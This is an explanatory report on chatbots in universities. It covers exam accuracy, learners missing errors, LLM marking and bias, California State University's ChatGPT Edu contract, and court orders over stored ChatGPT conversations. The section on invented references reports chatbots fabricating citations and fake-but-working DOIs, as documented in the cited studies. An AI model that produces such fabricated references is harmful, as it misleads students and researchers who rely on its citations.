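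*Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CFE-Bench, a harder test of 449 university homework and exam problems, mostly in physics, mathematics and engineering. The best model in February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 59.7% of them. This is lower than GPT-4's 65.8% because Gao and colleagues removed easy and multiple-choice questions, included diagrams, and gave no credit unless every requested value was right.

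The grading in this study was also stricter than at EPFL. A model extracted the final values and compared only those, and it accepted about one wrong answer among 305. It accepted about 20 when it compared whole answers with whole solutions, as was done at EPFL.

*Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) compared Gemini models' answers to programming students' questions with the teachers' original answers. The teachers' answers averaged 2.9 out of 5, and those from Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.3. The newer Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 4 on just over half of the questions, though nearly a fifth of its answers scored below 3.

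Greater accuracy also makes unsupervised assessments easier to pass, since students can submit a model's explanation instead of learning from it. Harder questions are only a partial remedy. GPT-4 scored 38 percentage points lower on EPFL's "very hard" undergraduate questions than on its "very easy" ones, but students generally struggled with the same questions. At Brown, Serrano made his take-home midterm harder than usual, and the average was still 96%. Borges and colleagues recommend supervised exams for factual knowledge and larger projects for applied skills, but they did not test any projects.

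The remaining errors can be hard to predict from what students find difficult. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), GPT-5.2 answered one physics question wrong in 97% of its attempts, though 87% of first-year students got it right. The researchers traced this to the question's translation. On CFE-Bench, models could often do each step of a long derivation but lost track of correct intermediate results. Giving them one such result helped nearly as much as breaking down a large part of the problem. Students may therefore benefit from checking a chatbot's working against a value they already know.

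### Invented references

A chatbot can cite an article that does not exist, giving it a plausible title, a real journal and an author who works in the field. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics and then searched for all 636 works it cited. Working without web search, GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Of GPT-4's real references, 24% had substantive errors such as a wrong volume or page number, so only about 62% of all its references were both real and free of such errors.

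Fabrication rates did not fall steadily in later studies. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o invented 35 of 176 references, or 20%. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and found rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that the share of invalid references ranged from 14% to 95%, with GPT-5 at 51%.

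The reported rate of invented references is, surprisingly, four times as high for GPT-5 as for the smaller GPT-5-mini. The two studies used different prompts and different ways of checking, which probably explains much of the gap. Comparisons within a study are safer, and they show large differences between models of about the same age.

Web search does not reliably solve the problem. It had no consistent effect in *GhostCite*, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models still invented references when they could search. A model with search can copy the details of an article it has found, but it can also write a reference without looking it up or combine details from several search results.

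Models invent references more often on less familiar topics. GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* summarises an earlier test of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 without web search. About a third of the references they suggested did not exist, and the real ones were far more heavily cited than those the papers' authors had chosen. A student writing on a narrow topic therefore faces a higher-than-average risk of invented references, and even the real ones may be those that are already widely cited.

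Even a low rate of invented references is a problem for an essay. If each reference has an independent 11.4% chance of being invented, a list of ten has a 70% chance of including at least one that is. In practice, invented references probably cluster in certain topics, so fewer essays would contain any, but some would contain several.

Students can catch these errors by looking up each title in a library database. Clicking the link is not enough, because GPT-4o supplied a DOI (the permanent identifier of an online article) for 33 of its 35 invented references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) recommends software that fetches each reference's details from an authoritative source instead of letting the model write them.

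Even experienced users don't always check what AI gives them. In a survey of researchers described in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations*, 87% said they always verified references from AI, yet 42% said they pasted in reference data without checking it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 29% gave both answers.

### Errors that students miss

Someone who is just learning a subject can check an invented reference more easily than a wrong explanation. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined an LLM's feedback on statistics exam questions. In one case the feedback mentioned birds and fish when the question was about owning dogs or cats, which any student would notice. In eight others it confused an ordinal variable, whose categories have an order, with a nominal one, whose categories don't. A student who didn't already know the difference could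 easily have learned it wrongly.

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific errors of this kind about the topic being studied. The 177 participants, who included college students and other adults, could check its answers in an online textbook or a search engine. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and participants earned a small bonus for using it.

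Participants whose chatbot made errors had only about a 15% chance of reporting one, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). They got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for those whose chatbot made no errors. Some may have noticed a mistake without reporting it, but the low scores suggest that most did not notice.

The fall of about 35 percentage points applies when the error is on exactly the point a student needs. If such errors affected one practice problem in 20, the average score would fall by less than two percentage points. AI tutors in actual use may err less often. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British schools in which supervising tutors found factual errors in five of 3,617 messages drafted by an AI tutor. But a tutor's messages often ask questions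 instead of explaining, so they contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

Participants missed so many errors because many of them checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, and a beginner knows too little to notice a conflict. Those with less trust in the chatbot reported errors more often. More accurate chatbots may make this problem worse, because students who rarely see a mistake have little reason to keep checking.

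The harm also varied between groups. Non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors, and women and people with less knowledge of statistics had larger falls in their practice scores. The study was not fully randomised, and with only 177 participants, its comparisons between groups are less certain than its overall result.

In a randomised experiment reported in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues gave 252 learners twelve mathematics problems with feedback that was always correct, wrong half the time or always wrong, or with no feedback at all. Learners whose feedback was always correct improved more between the first test and the last than those who got no feedback, but so did learners whose feedback was always wrong. Feedback that was wrong half the time had no significant advantage over no feedback.

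Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners who got only wrong feedback noticed the errors and worked through the problems more carefully. Those learners did spend more time and report more confusion than the group without feedback. Half-wrong feedback may be harder to use because learners have to work out which half to trust. But with about 63 learners in each group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 0.35 SD, so the unexpected pattern could be partly due to chance. Both tests also used the same questions, and working out one answer with the help of obvious mistakes is easier than learning a new concept from a convincing false explanation.

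Changing how a chatbot writes helps only somewhat. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, found that shorter replies helped learners spot faulty logic. When a chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners accepted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. That is understandable, because a warning on every answer does not help students tell right answers from wrong ones.

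### Language models as markers

When an LLM marks assessed work, its errors can affect a student's degree. Marking is easiest to automate when it consists of checking for specific items. In *Assessing the Ability of a Large Language Model*, ChatGPT and the people who had played the patients scored 168 medical students' notes on an 85-item checklist. ChatGPT made errors on 1.0% of the items, compared with 7.2% for the people.

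Essays require more judgement. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) compares marks given by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with the official marks for 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The correlation between the best single model's ranking of the assignments and the ranking by official marks was 0.67 at Cambridge, 0.46 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan. In earlier studies of comparable work, correlations between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93, so only the Cambridge result is clearly within the human range.

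All three models used too narrow a range of marks. On average, their individual and combined marks were about 12 too low for first-class work (70 and above) and about 12 too high for work below 50. Students also ask chatbots how good their drafts are, and a student whose essay deserves 45 might be told it is worth about 57.

Any second marker's marks would show some bunching relative to the official marks, because a very high or low mark is partly luck. If two human markers' marks are equally spread and correlate at between 0.47 and 0.93, answers that the first marker places 10 marks apart will be 4.7 to 9.3 marks apart, on average, when the second marks them. The models placed such answers only 2.5 to 3 marks apart, so luck alone does not explain their bunching. Telling the models to avoid bunching did not improve any model's accuracy, and giving them the university's full marking criteria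 made Gemini less accurate.

Agreement was much higher between repeated marks from the same model. When each model marked 165 assignments five times, 87% to 99% of them kept the same degree class, depending on the model. The models were run at the setting that minimises randomness, so marks from an ordinary chatbot may vary more. Repeating the marking can't correct a consistent error, and using another model helps little, because all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were unrelated.

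Results can be better on exams with more definite answers. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) reports that the stronger commercial models marked two computer-science exams with errors no larger than the disagreement between human graders. But the best model on one exam was not the best on the other. There was also a practical problem in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), where Gemini 3.5 Flash produced unusable results until the researchers split the scripts into three batches.

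### Marks for different groups of students

An AI marker can agree well with human markers on average and still score some groups differently than they do. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested a model adapted for marking on 12,100 TOEFL essays by people with 11 first languages. The model put 78% of the essays in the same band (low, medium or high) as the official score, but its scores differed systematically from the official ones for some first languages. The official scores come from people who may have biases of their own, so the study doesn't show whether the model or the human scorers are fairer.

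A direct test for bias is to change only the student's identity. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) describes ChatGPT giving a primary-school essay a higher score when researchers attributed it to a "White" student than when they attributed it to a "Black" one. Because this was a single essay, the difference could be ordinary variation between two runs. A convincing test would repeat the comparison many times with university essays.

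Removing names may not be enough to prevent biased marking. Corsi and colleagues cite evidence that models can infer a writer's gender, race and first language from the text, and that the biases are strongest when the inference is correct. In their own data, the models' combined marks were related to 20 of 33 features such as vocabulary, readability and length, while human marks were related to only five. Combining marks removes some random noise, which makes such links easier to detect. Still, a marker that gives more weight to style could disadvantage students writing in a second language even if their ideas are just as good. Corsi and colleagues did not compare groups of students, so they can't show whether this happened.

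### One exam marked by three generations of AI

The date of a test can affect its results more than anything else about it. *What a difference two years make* (Kortemeyer, 2026) compared three AI systems on the same 252 handwritten thermodynamics exams from ETH Zurich, another Swiss university. The table gives *R*², the share of the variation in the AI's marks that a straight-line fit to the teaching assistants' marks explains.

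| Study published | Main models | Whole exam | One diagram question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4V and GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.003 |
| 2025 | GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 0.43 to 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.94 | 0.80 |

On the diagram question, the 2024 systems' marks were almost unrelated to the teaching assistants' marks. Those systems first turned each drawing into a written description, so the marking model had no access to details the description left out. GPT-6 Astra read the scanned pages directly. It also had a more detailed marking scheme, so the better model accounts for only part of the improvement. Out of 69.5 points, its totals were still nearly two points higher than the teaching assistants', and it recommended human review for parts of the exam that contained more than a third of the marking decisions.

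The publication year can mislead readers about how recent the models are. The 2025 study was submitted in October 2024, so the models it covers were already old when it was published.

Reviews add a further delay. *The Use of ChatGPT in Higher Education* (Apata and Kwok, 2025) covers 58 studies published up to April 2024. Of these, 21 differed on ChatGPT's accuracy and reliability, and the review counts 11 as positive, five as negative and five as mixed. These studies report what students and teachers thought, and several of the "positive" ones are about whether ChatGPT was useful or easy to use. The review covers both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but does not separate them in this count. The choice of model alone could change a study's verdict, since GPT-3.5 invented references at three times the rate of GPT-4. The count therefore doesn't show whether the studies disagreed about the same software,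 and students in late 2026 use neither model.

Naming the model and date makes a finding easier to interpret, but the result may not hold in another course. A department considering an AI marker would need to test the current version on scripts its own staff have already marked, and repeat the test after each update. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) reports that a team at Purdue University had to revisit its example scores when it changed models. The team used three OpenAI models to score about 1,200 students' applications to a research programme. For the weaker applications, the highest and lowest of the three scores typically differed by four points or more out of 18.

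## Who has access: UK student surveys and California State University

The quality of a chatbot's answers depends partly on the model, and not every student can pay for the best one. Some universities have started buying chatbot licences for everyone, partly to make access fairer, but a shared licence removes only some kinds of inequality. Students may differ in whether they have a chatbot, whether they have a paid version with fewer limits, how skilfully they use it and how much they gain from it. Most surveys record who uses AI, which doesn't measure any of these differences directly, because a student with every advantage may not want to use it.

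### Social grade and family background

Stephenson and Armstrong compare students in the HEPI poll by social grade, a British classification based on the job of a household's main earner. Among students from households where that person had a managerial or professional job, 59% had used AI to generate text that academic year, compared with 51% where the main earner did manual work or was unemployed. Students from better-off households were also more likely to use AI to write code (20% against 13%) and analyse data (19% against 13%). There was apparently no significant difference for other uses, such as summarising textbooks or editing.

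The poll surveyed about a thousand students, so the margin of error for the eight-point gap in text generation is roughly six points. The true gap could be anywhere from two to 14 points.

Stephenson and Armstrong say the cause of the gap is unclear and point out that ChatGPT has a free version. Only 17% of all students said that expensive tools made them less likely to use AI, down from 20% a year earlier. They don't break this figure down by social grade, so cost could still matter more to poorer students. Subject choice could explain some of the gap in coding and data analysis, if students from better-off households more often take courses that require these skills.

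The share of students who say their university provides AI tools rose from 9% in the 2024 survey to 23% in 2025 and 38% in 2026. Half of students think their university should provide them. Students most often named ChatGPT as a tool they get, but some may have meant only that their university lets them use the free version. Microsoft Copilot came second. A basic version comes with Microsoft Office, so some universities may provide it without having decided to buy an AI tool.

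The HEPI report also recommends training for new students because a third of them arrive "without prior experience of using AI". That figure comes from a question about using generative AI at school. The 33% who said they hadn't could still have used it at home. Most of them had used AI by the time of the poll, since only 5% of all the students polled had used none that year, so few of them lack access, though they may have less practice than their classmates.

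In the United States, St. Olaf College's *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* (2026) seems to show the opposite pattern. At this small Minnesota college, 23% of first-generation students (the first in their families to go to college) used AI often or very often, compared with 13% of all respondents. The figure for international students was 37%. Only 529 students answered, about a third of those invited. If many of the international students are also first-generation, they could account for part of the higher first-generation figure.

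The British and American results could both be true of the same students. HEPI counted everyone who had used a tool that year, while the St. Olaf figures cover frequent users. Suppose 59 of 100 better-off students use a chatbot, ten of them often, while 51 of 100 poorer students use one, 20 of them often. The better-off students are then more likely to use AI at all but less likely to use it often. Perhaps students whose parents can't help with an essay or pay someone else to help rely on a chatbot more once they have started.

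The two surveys also measure background differently, one by whether students are first-generation and the other by social grade. A student whose parent is a manager without a degree can be both first-generation and from a high social grade.

### California State University buys ChatGPT for everyone

California State University (CSU) has 22 campuses and about 470,000 students. Roughly half of the students are Hispanic, and more than a quarter of the undergraduates are first-generation, according to Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026). In January 2025 CSU signed a contract with OpenAI for ChatGPT Edu, a version of ChatGPT sold to educational institutions. It paid $17 million for 18 months and did not invite competing bids.

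Equal access was one of the stated aims. *ChatGPT Edu Frequently Asked Questions*, from Chico State, a CSU campus, describes CSU as "committed to closing equity and accessibility gaps". Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* (2026) reports that some campuses and individuals had been paying for their own upgraded accounts. Zach Justus, a communications professor at Chico State, told NPR, in a report republished by Michigan Public, that without a shared licence CSU would be "systematically advantaging students with more financial resources". Officials also wanted to prepare students for jobs that involve AI, and an internal planning document from December 2024 called the partnership "a huge branding" opportunity.

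In May 2026 CSU renewed the contract for three years at $13 million a year, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California State University renews controversial system-wide contract with OpenAI* (2026). Recent graduates can now keep their accounts for a year, according to San José State University's *ChatGPT SJSU FAQ*. The table compares the two CSU contracts with a deal that the University of Southern California, a private university, announced in December 2025. The figures for that deal and for the first contract's coverage come from the Los Angeles Times's *A $17-million bet brought ChatGPT to CSU campuses* (2026).

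| Contract | Cost per year | Students and staff covered | Cost per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSU, 2025 | $11.3 million | 523,000 | $22 |
| CSU, 2026 renewal | $13 million | 533,000 | $24 |
| University of Southern California | $3.1 million | 80,000 | $39 |

The price per person is low, but $13 million is about 9% of the $144 million in budget cuts CSU was facing when it renewed. More than 3,300 people signed a petition against the contract, over half of them CSU students or employees. Martha Kenney, a San Francisco State professor who helped write the petition, argues that general-purpose chatbots are a poor fit for a university whose work depends on reliable, cited evidence. CSU's chief information officer, Ed Clark, replied that the petition didn't reflect overall opinion and that an advisory committee of students, faculty and staff had unanimously recommended renewal. *SDSU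 students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (Hyson, 2026) reports a later protest at San Diego State on 20 October.

The University of California, a separate public system, signed an agreement with OpenAI in November 2026. A spokesperson justified it by saying that access to AI was "currently uneven among students", according to Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). The agreement costs $1.2 million a year, less than a tenth of CSU's price. But the announced terms are mainly about training materials, workshops and career advice, so the price may not include a premium account for every student.

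### Accounts, use and skill

By September 2025, CSU students and staff had activated more than 140,000 ChatGPT Edu accounts, according to Chico State's student newspaper, The Orion. That is about 27% of the people covered. *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026) reports that the share was roughly 47% a year later. At that rate, the renewed contract costs about $52 a year for each activated account.

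Students may activate an account and hardly use it. One senior at Cal Poly San Luis Obispo told the Los Angeles Times that he had opened his once. In CSU's own survey in autumn 2025, around 84% of respondents used ChatGPT. Only about a quarter of those users said they used CSU's version, while the vast majority said they used the free one.

In the Cal State Student Association's *CSU Students' Response to the CSU AI Initiative* (2026), student representatives say many of their peers didn't know they had a university account, and others preferred the free version because they feared the university could monitor what they typed. If this fear is more common among students who already worry about false accusations, a university account may be least helpful to these students, who most need reassurance.

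ChatGPT Edu may also have offered too little to make switching worthwhile. At launch, the licence allowed ten messages every five hours with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's best-known model, and unlimited messages with a smaller one, according to Cal State Fullerton's *ChatGPT General FAQ*. The contract included a separate price for raising the limit. Faculty critics writing for the AAUP, an American association of professors, argue that the only difference from the free version is that OpenAI doesn't train its models on users' conversations, but OpenAI also lists higher message limits and more advanced features. The cap suggests the practical advantage was modest in 2025, though Torres describes access under the renewed contract as unlimited.

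Access to the same chatbot doesn't give students the same skill in using it. By April 2026, only 0.7% of CSU students, about 3,300 people, had completed the voluntary training, compared with 16% of faculty. Low interest can't fully explain this, because about half of the students in the CSU survey wanted formal training. California State University's *Ahead of the Curve* (2026), a summary of the results, reports that 53% of first-generation students wanted it, compared with 45% of others. Many students, especially those with jobs, are likely to miss a course they have to find and finish in their own time. San Diego State instead requires all first-year students to earn a short qualification in using AI, according to Local News Matters (2026).

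Students also learn to use AI in their ordinary courses, where the rules on it vary widely. Among the faculty who responded, 18% forbade AI, 22% discouraged it, 19% encouraged it and 6% required it. Students with identical accounts can therefore get very different amounts of practice, depending on who teaches them. The student association's complaint that "access alone is not equity" fairly describes this problem.

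### What would show that a gap had narrowed

CSU's summary describes AI use as "virtually identical" across racial, ethnic and first-generation lines. Regular use varied by no more than five percentage points between racial and ethnic groups, a small gap but not so different from the eight points between social grades in Britain. The summary doesn't compare students by income. The 80,626 respondents were about 17% of the student body and had chosen to take part. A sample that large has very little sampling error, but the results could still be biased if students with no interest in AI ignored the survey.

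Even if use was equal in autumn 2025, the contract may not be the reason. Most students still used the free version, so free access may already have made basic use equal before CSU paid. To find out, researchers would need figures for the same groups from before the purchase, and some exist. San Diego State University's *AI Survey* covered 7,811 students at the university in autumn 2023 and 10,162 in autumn 2024. San Diego State University (2024) also compared results from six institutions, including the CSU campuses at Chico, Fullerton and Northridge.

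A simple comparison of before and after could still mislead. Chatbots improved over those years, and free versions may have narrowed the gap everywhere. Researchers would therefore need a similar university without a contract:

effect on the gap = change in the gap at CSU − change in the gap at the other university

Suppose that 20% of better-off CSU students and 8% of poorer ones used a premium chatbot before the contract, and 50% and 45% did afterwards. The gap would have narrowed from 12 points to five. If the gap at the other university fell from 12 points to nine over the same period, three of the seven points would probably have closed without the contract, and the contract would account for the other four. The same calculation works for skill or exam results, but each needs its own measure, since a survey of who has opened an account doesn't show who can spot a wrong answer.

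CSU's published results cover use and opinion. Clark cites the 64% of students who said AI had positively affected their learning, but that question covered every AI tool, including free ones, and 65% of students were sceptical that AI benefits education. A session on 30 September 2026, listed in EDUCAUSE's *Ahead of the Curve* (2026), was to preview findings from a repeat survey. A second survey can show whether more students have moved to the university's version, but not whether they learned more.

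The University of Maryland ran a randomised trial to measure how its own AI study assistant affected learning before offering it to the whole campus. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that only 15% of the students in the trial used the assistant. The university has put off a wider release.

Low use makes an effect very hard to detect. If the assistant raised users' scores by 0.2 SD and 15% of the students offered it used it, the average gain among all students offered it would be 0.03 SD. A trial would need about 17,000 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that gain. Maryland got its result from a trial, which cost much less than a campus-wide launch would have.

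Everyone at CSU has access, so the university can no longer withhold it from a comparison group. It could still offer training to a random half of the students who ask for it, much as the Chilean trial assigned advice by email, and then compare results on unaided tests. Testing whether first-generation students gained more than others would require a larger trial than measuring only the average effect. A trial of about 3,100 students, half of them first-generation, could detect a difference of 0.2 SD between the two groups' gains and would involve fewer than 1% of CSU's students.

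### Who gains and who refrains

Equal access could widen the gap in results if stronger students benefit more. At Middlebury, the same-day gain was about 0.05 standard deviations (SD) for the weakest quarter of students and up to 0.40 SD for stronger ones. If that pattern held elsewhere, giving everyone the same chatbot would widen the gap by about a third of an SD. However, each quarter of the class had only around 50 students, so the margin of error for the difference between two such gains is roughly 0.8 SD, and the weaker students could just as well have gained more. Another concern is that in the large American trial where a course tutor lowered grades, the loss appeared larger for first-generation students.

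Men in the HEPI poll were 12 percentage points more likely than women to have used AI at school, a slightly smaller gap than the year before. Subject choice may explain part of the gap. About 59% of students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics had used AI at school, more than in any other field, and men are more likely to study some of these subjects. Comparing men and women on the same course would show how much of the gap remains.

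Bans could also affect the gap between men and women. A ban reduces use only among students who obey it, so if women are more likely to obey, bans would leave men with more practice and perhaps higher marks. In the HEPI poll, 21% of students said a ban or discouragement by their university made them less likely to use AI, down from 31% a year earlier, but Stephenson and Armstrong don't report separate figures for men and women. Researchers could test this by describing the same course to all students, telling a random half that it bans AI, and asking everyone whether they would use AI on the course.

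Some students who follow a ban on AI feel that it puts them at a disadvantage. One wrote in the HEPI survey that classmates who use AI are "scoring higher for not even doing their own work".

Many students who don't use AI have chosen not to. At St. Olaf, 28% of all students and nearly half of humanities students had never used it during the school year. The share of British students who said the environmental impact put them off rose from 15% to 23% in a year. A computer science student at San José State told NPR that she had been using AI for coding "as a crutch" and decided she should stop. Surveys of use count students who choose not to use AI together with those who can't afford a subscription or don't know how to start, although a free account would help only those held back by cost or inexperience. If the San José State student is right about how AI affected her learning, using it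 less may even have been an advantage.

Students writing in a second language can use chatbots to improve their wording, so that awkward English doesn't hide a good argument from a marker. In the HEPI poll, 31% of all students had used AI for translation or language support, and the high rate of use among international students at St. Olaf may partly reflect this need. But frequent use doesn't show that these students gain more than others. They also face particular risks, since AI detectors may flag the polished text, and in the experiment with a faulty statistics chatbot, non-native speakers were less likely to report its errors.

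A good test of the benefit would have markers score the same students' essays before and after AI had corrected the language, without knowing which version they were reading. This would measure how much the students' language had lowered their marks. The test would also compare these students' unaided writing at the end of the year with that of similar students who had worked without AI, to see whether the help had reduced their practice in English.

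### Evidence from poorer countries

Britain and California are wealthy places where nearly all students can use a free chatbot. Two of the reviews described earlier found that most of the research comes from similarly wealthy places. Where students share a phone or pay for data by the megabyte, whether they can use a chatbot at all may matter much more than whether they have the paid version.

A few of the experiments described earlier measured effects on learning outside rich countries. The trial in Sierra Leone found a gain and the Turkish experiment found a loss with a standard chatbot, but both took place in schools, so they can't show what would happen when university students use their own devices. The dental students in Wuhan, who did better after training with ChatGPT, were in higher education, but they trained for only a week, and China's large cities have far better internet access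 than many poorer places. The Chilean trial took place at a university, but the World Bank classes Chile as a high-income country.

A contract like CSU's would also be harder to afford. At $24 a person, a university with 40,000 students would pay almost $1 million a year, and its students would still need a device and a connection. A trial at such a university could compare a chatbot licence with spending the same money on data allowances or human tutors, which students might need more.

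## A court order to keep ChatGPT conversations, and student privacy

A university that buys chatbot accounts for its students changes what happens to the text they type. In May 2025 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. The order covered students' personal accounts but, according to OpenAI, not those bought by universities.

### What OpenAI had to keep

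The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, claiming that OpenAI had infringed the newspaper's copyright by training language models on its articles. The Times and other news organisations also allege that people use ChatGPT to read their articles without paying. To support that claim, they wanted logs of users' conversations with ChatGPT.

OpenAI normally removes a deleted conversation from its systems within 30 days. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set the deleted conversations apart or anonymise them. By May OpenAI had still not said whether it would do this without a court order. On 13 May she ordered the company to keep "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI*, Wang, 2025).

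Wang was concerned that people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall might delete the evidence. OpenAI (2025) objected that nobody had shown this happens, and that the news organisations had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant to their claims. Even so, 0.006% of ten billion conversations is 600,000. A second judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete conversations because they may be infringing copyright.

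The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to save new conversations. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended it as of 26 September, after about four and a half months. OpenAI must still keep what it had already saved, except for requests sent from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The exception depends on where the request came from, so it wouldn't cover a French student who used ChatGPT during an exchange year in Boston. OpenAI must also keep new conversations from accounts linked to about 90 web domains, most of which are news sites and none of which belongs to a university.

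OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) describes the saved data as dating from April to September 2025, although the order began in mid-May, presumably because conversations deleted in mid-April could still have been awaiting removal. If a student deleted a conversation that summer, it disappeared from the account, but a copy stayed in separate storage that only a small legal and security team at OpenAI could open. The lawsuit was still awaiting a ruling in November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), so OpenAI may have to keep the copies for some time.

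### The conversations that lawyers received

In October 2025 OpenAI said it would not hand over the saved data "at this time". The plaintiffs' lawyers did receive conversations from a different set, which OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes as a random sample of 20 million conversations from consumer accounts, dating from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI had kept these in the ordinary course of business. The sample therefore probably excluded any conversation a student had deleted in 2023, but it could have included those left in the chat history.

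The plaintiffs had first asked the court for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October 2025 it proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. The National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that even conversations unrelated to news could bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. The judges thought that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order limiting use of the data protected users well enough. OpenAI has since complied, according to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

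Any one conversation was unlikely to be in the sample, but students have many conversations. OpenAI retains "tens of billions" of conversations. If the 20 million in the sample came from 40 billion, one in 2,000 was included, and a student with 500 conversations from those two years had about a 22% chance that at least one was in the sample.

Removing names and passwords makes the writer harder to identify, but a student who asked for feedback on a dissertation about the flood defences in her own village could still be recognisable from the topic. The practical risk to most students was probably low, because only outside lawyers and their consultants were to see the text, under restrictions on copying and printing.

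Stein also compared the case with one about secretly recorded phone calls. He thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy because they had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, as quoted in Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery*. That description fits a student who chose to use ChatGPT at home better than one whose course requires a chatbot.

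In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as anonymous and "recently discovered". OpenAI's assurance that the disclosure did not affect university accounts was about the earlier 20 million conversations, so the 88 million may include some from those accounts. Other companies face similar demands. OpenAI says Anthropic was willing to produce five million of its users' conversations in a separate lawsuit.

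### The same question in different accounts

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for help with an essay on depression and mentions her own diagnosis. She could type this into a personal ChatGPT account, into ChatGPT Edu, or into a course tutor that sends her question to OpenAI through its application programming interface (API), which companies and universities use to connect their own software to OpenAI. OpenAI's rules for her text differ in each case, even if the answer is the same.

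| | Personal account (Free, Plus or Pro) | ChatGPT Edu | Course tutor using OpenAI's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on conversations | On by default; the student can opt out | Off by default | Off by default |
| Who controls how long conversations are kept | The student | University administrators | The tutor's operator, with OpenAI's own logs normally removed after 30 days |
| 2025 order to keep deleted data | Covered | Not covered, according to OpenAI | Covered, unless the operator had an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing |
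| Sample of 20 million | Possibly included | Not included, according to OpenAI | Not included, according to OpenAI |

The evidence that ChatGPT Edu is exempt comes from OpenAI, but there is good reason to believe it. Wang's order made no exceptions, but OpenAI reports that she excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, at a hearing on 27 May. In its objection a week later, OpenAI told the court that the order now covered only consumer ChatGPT and the API, a description the other side could easily have challenged if it were false. However, the objection's definition of consumer ChatGPT omits the Team version, which OpenAI's website lists as covered.

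An exemption from the order helps only students who use the exempt account, and most of the ChatGPT users surveyed at California State University were still using the free version.

A university account also gives the university more control over the conversations. Its administrators decide how long to keep them, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* lists a compliance platform through which customers can obtain audit data on their workspace. Lecturers don't necessarily read students' questions, but a student on a course that bans AI may reasonably worry more about the university that marks her work than about OpenAI. Australian Catholic University asked some accused students for their internet search histories, and a stored chatbot conversation would be more revealing. A university could ease the worry by publishing who may open a conversation, on what grounds, and when it deletes the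 records.

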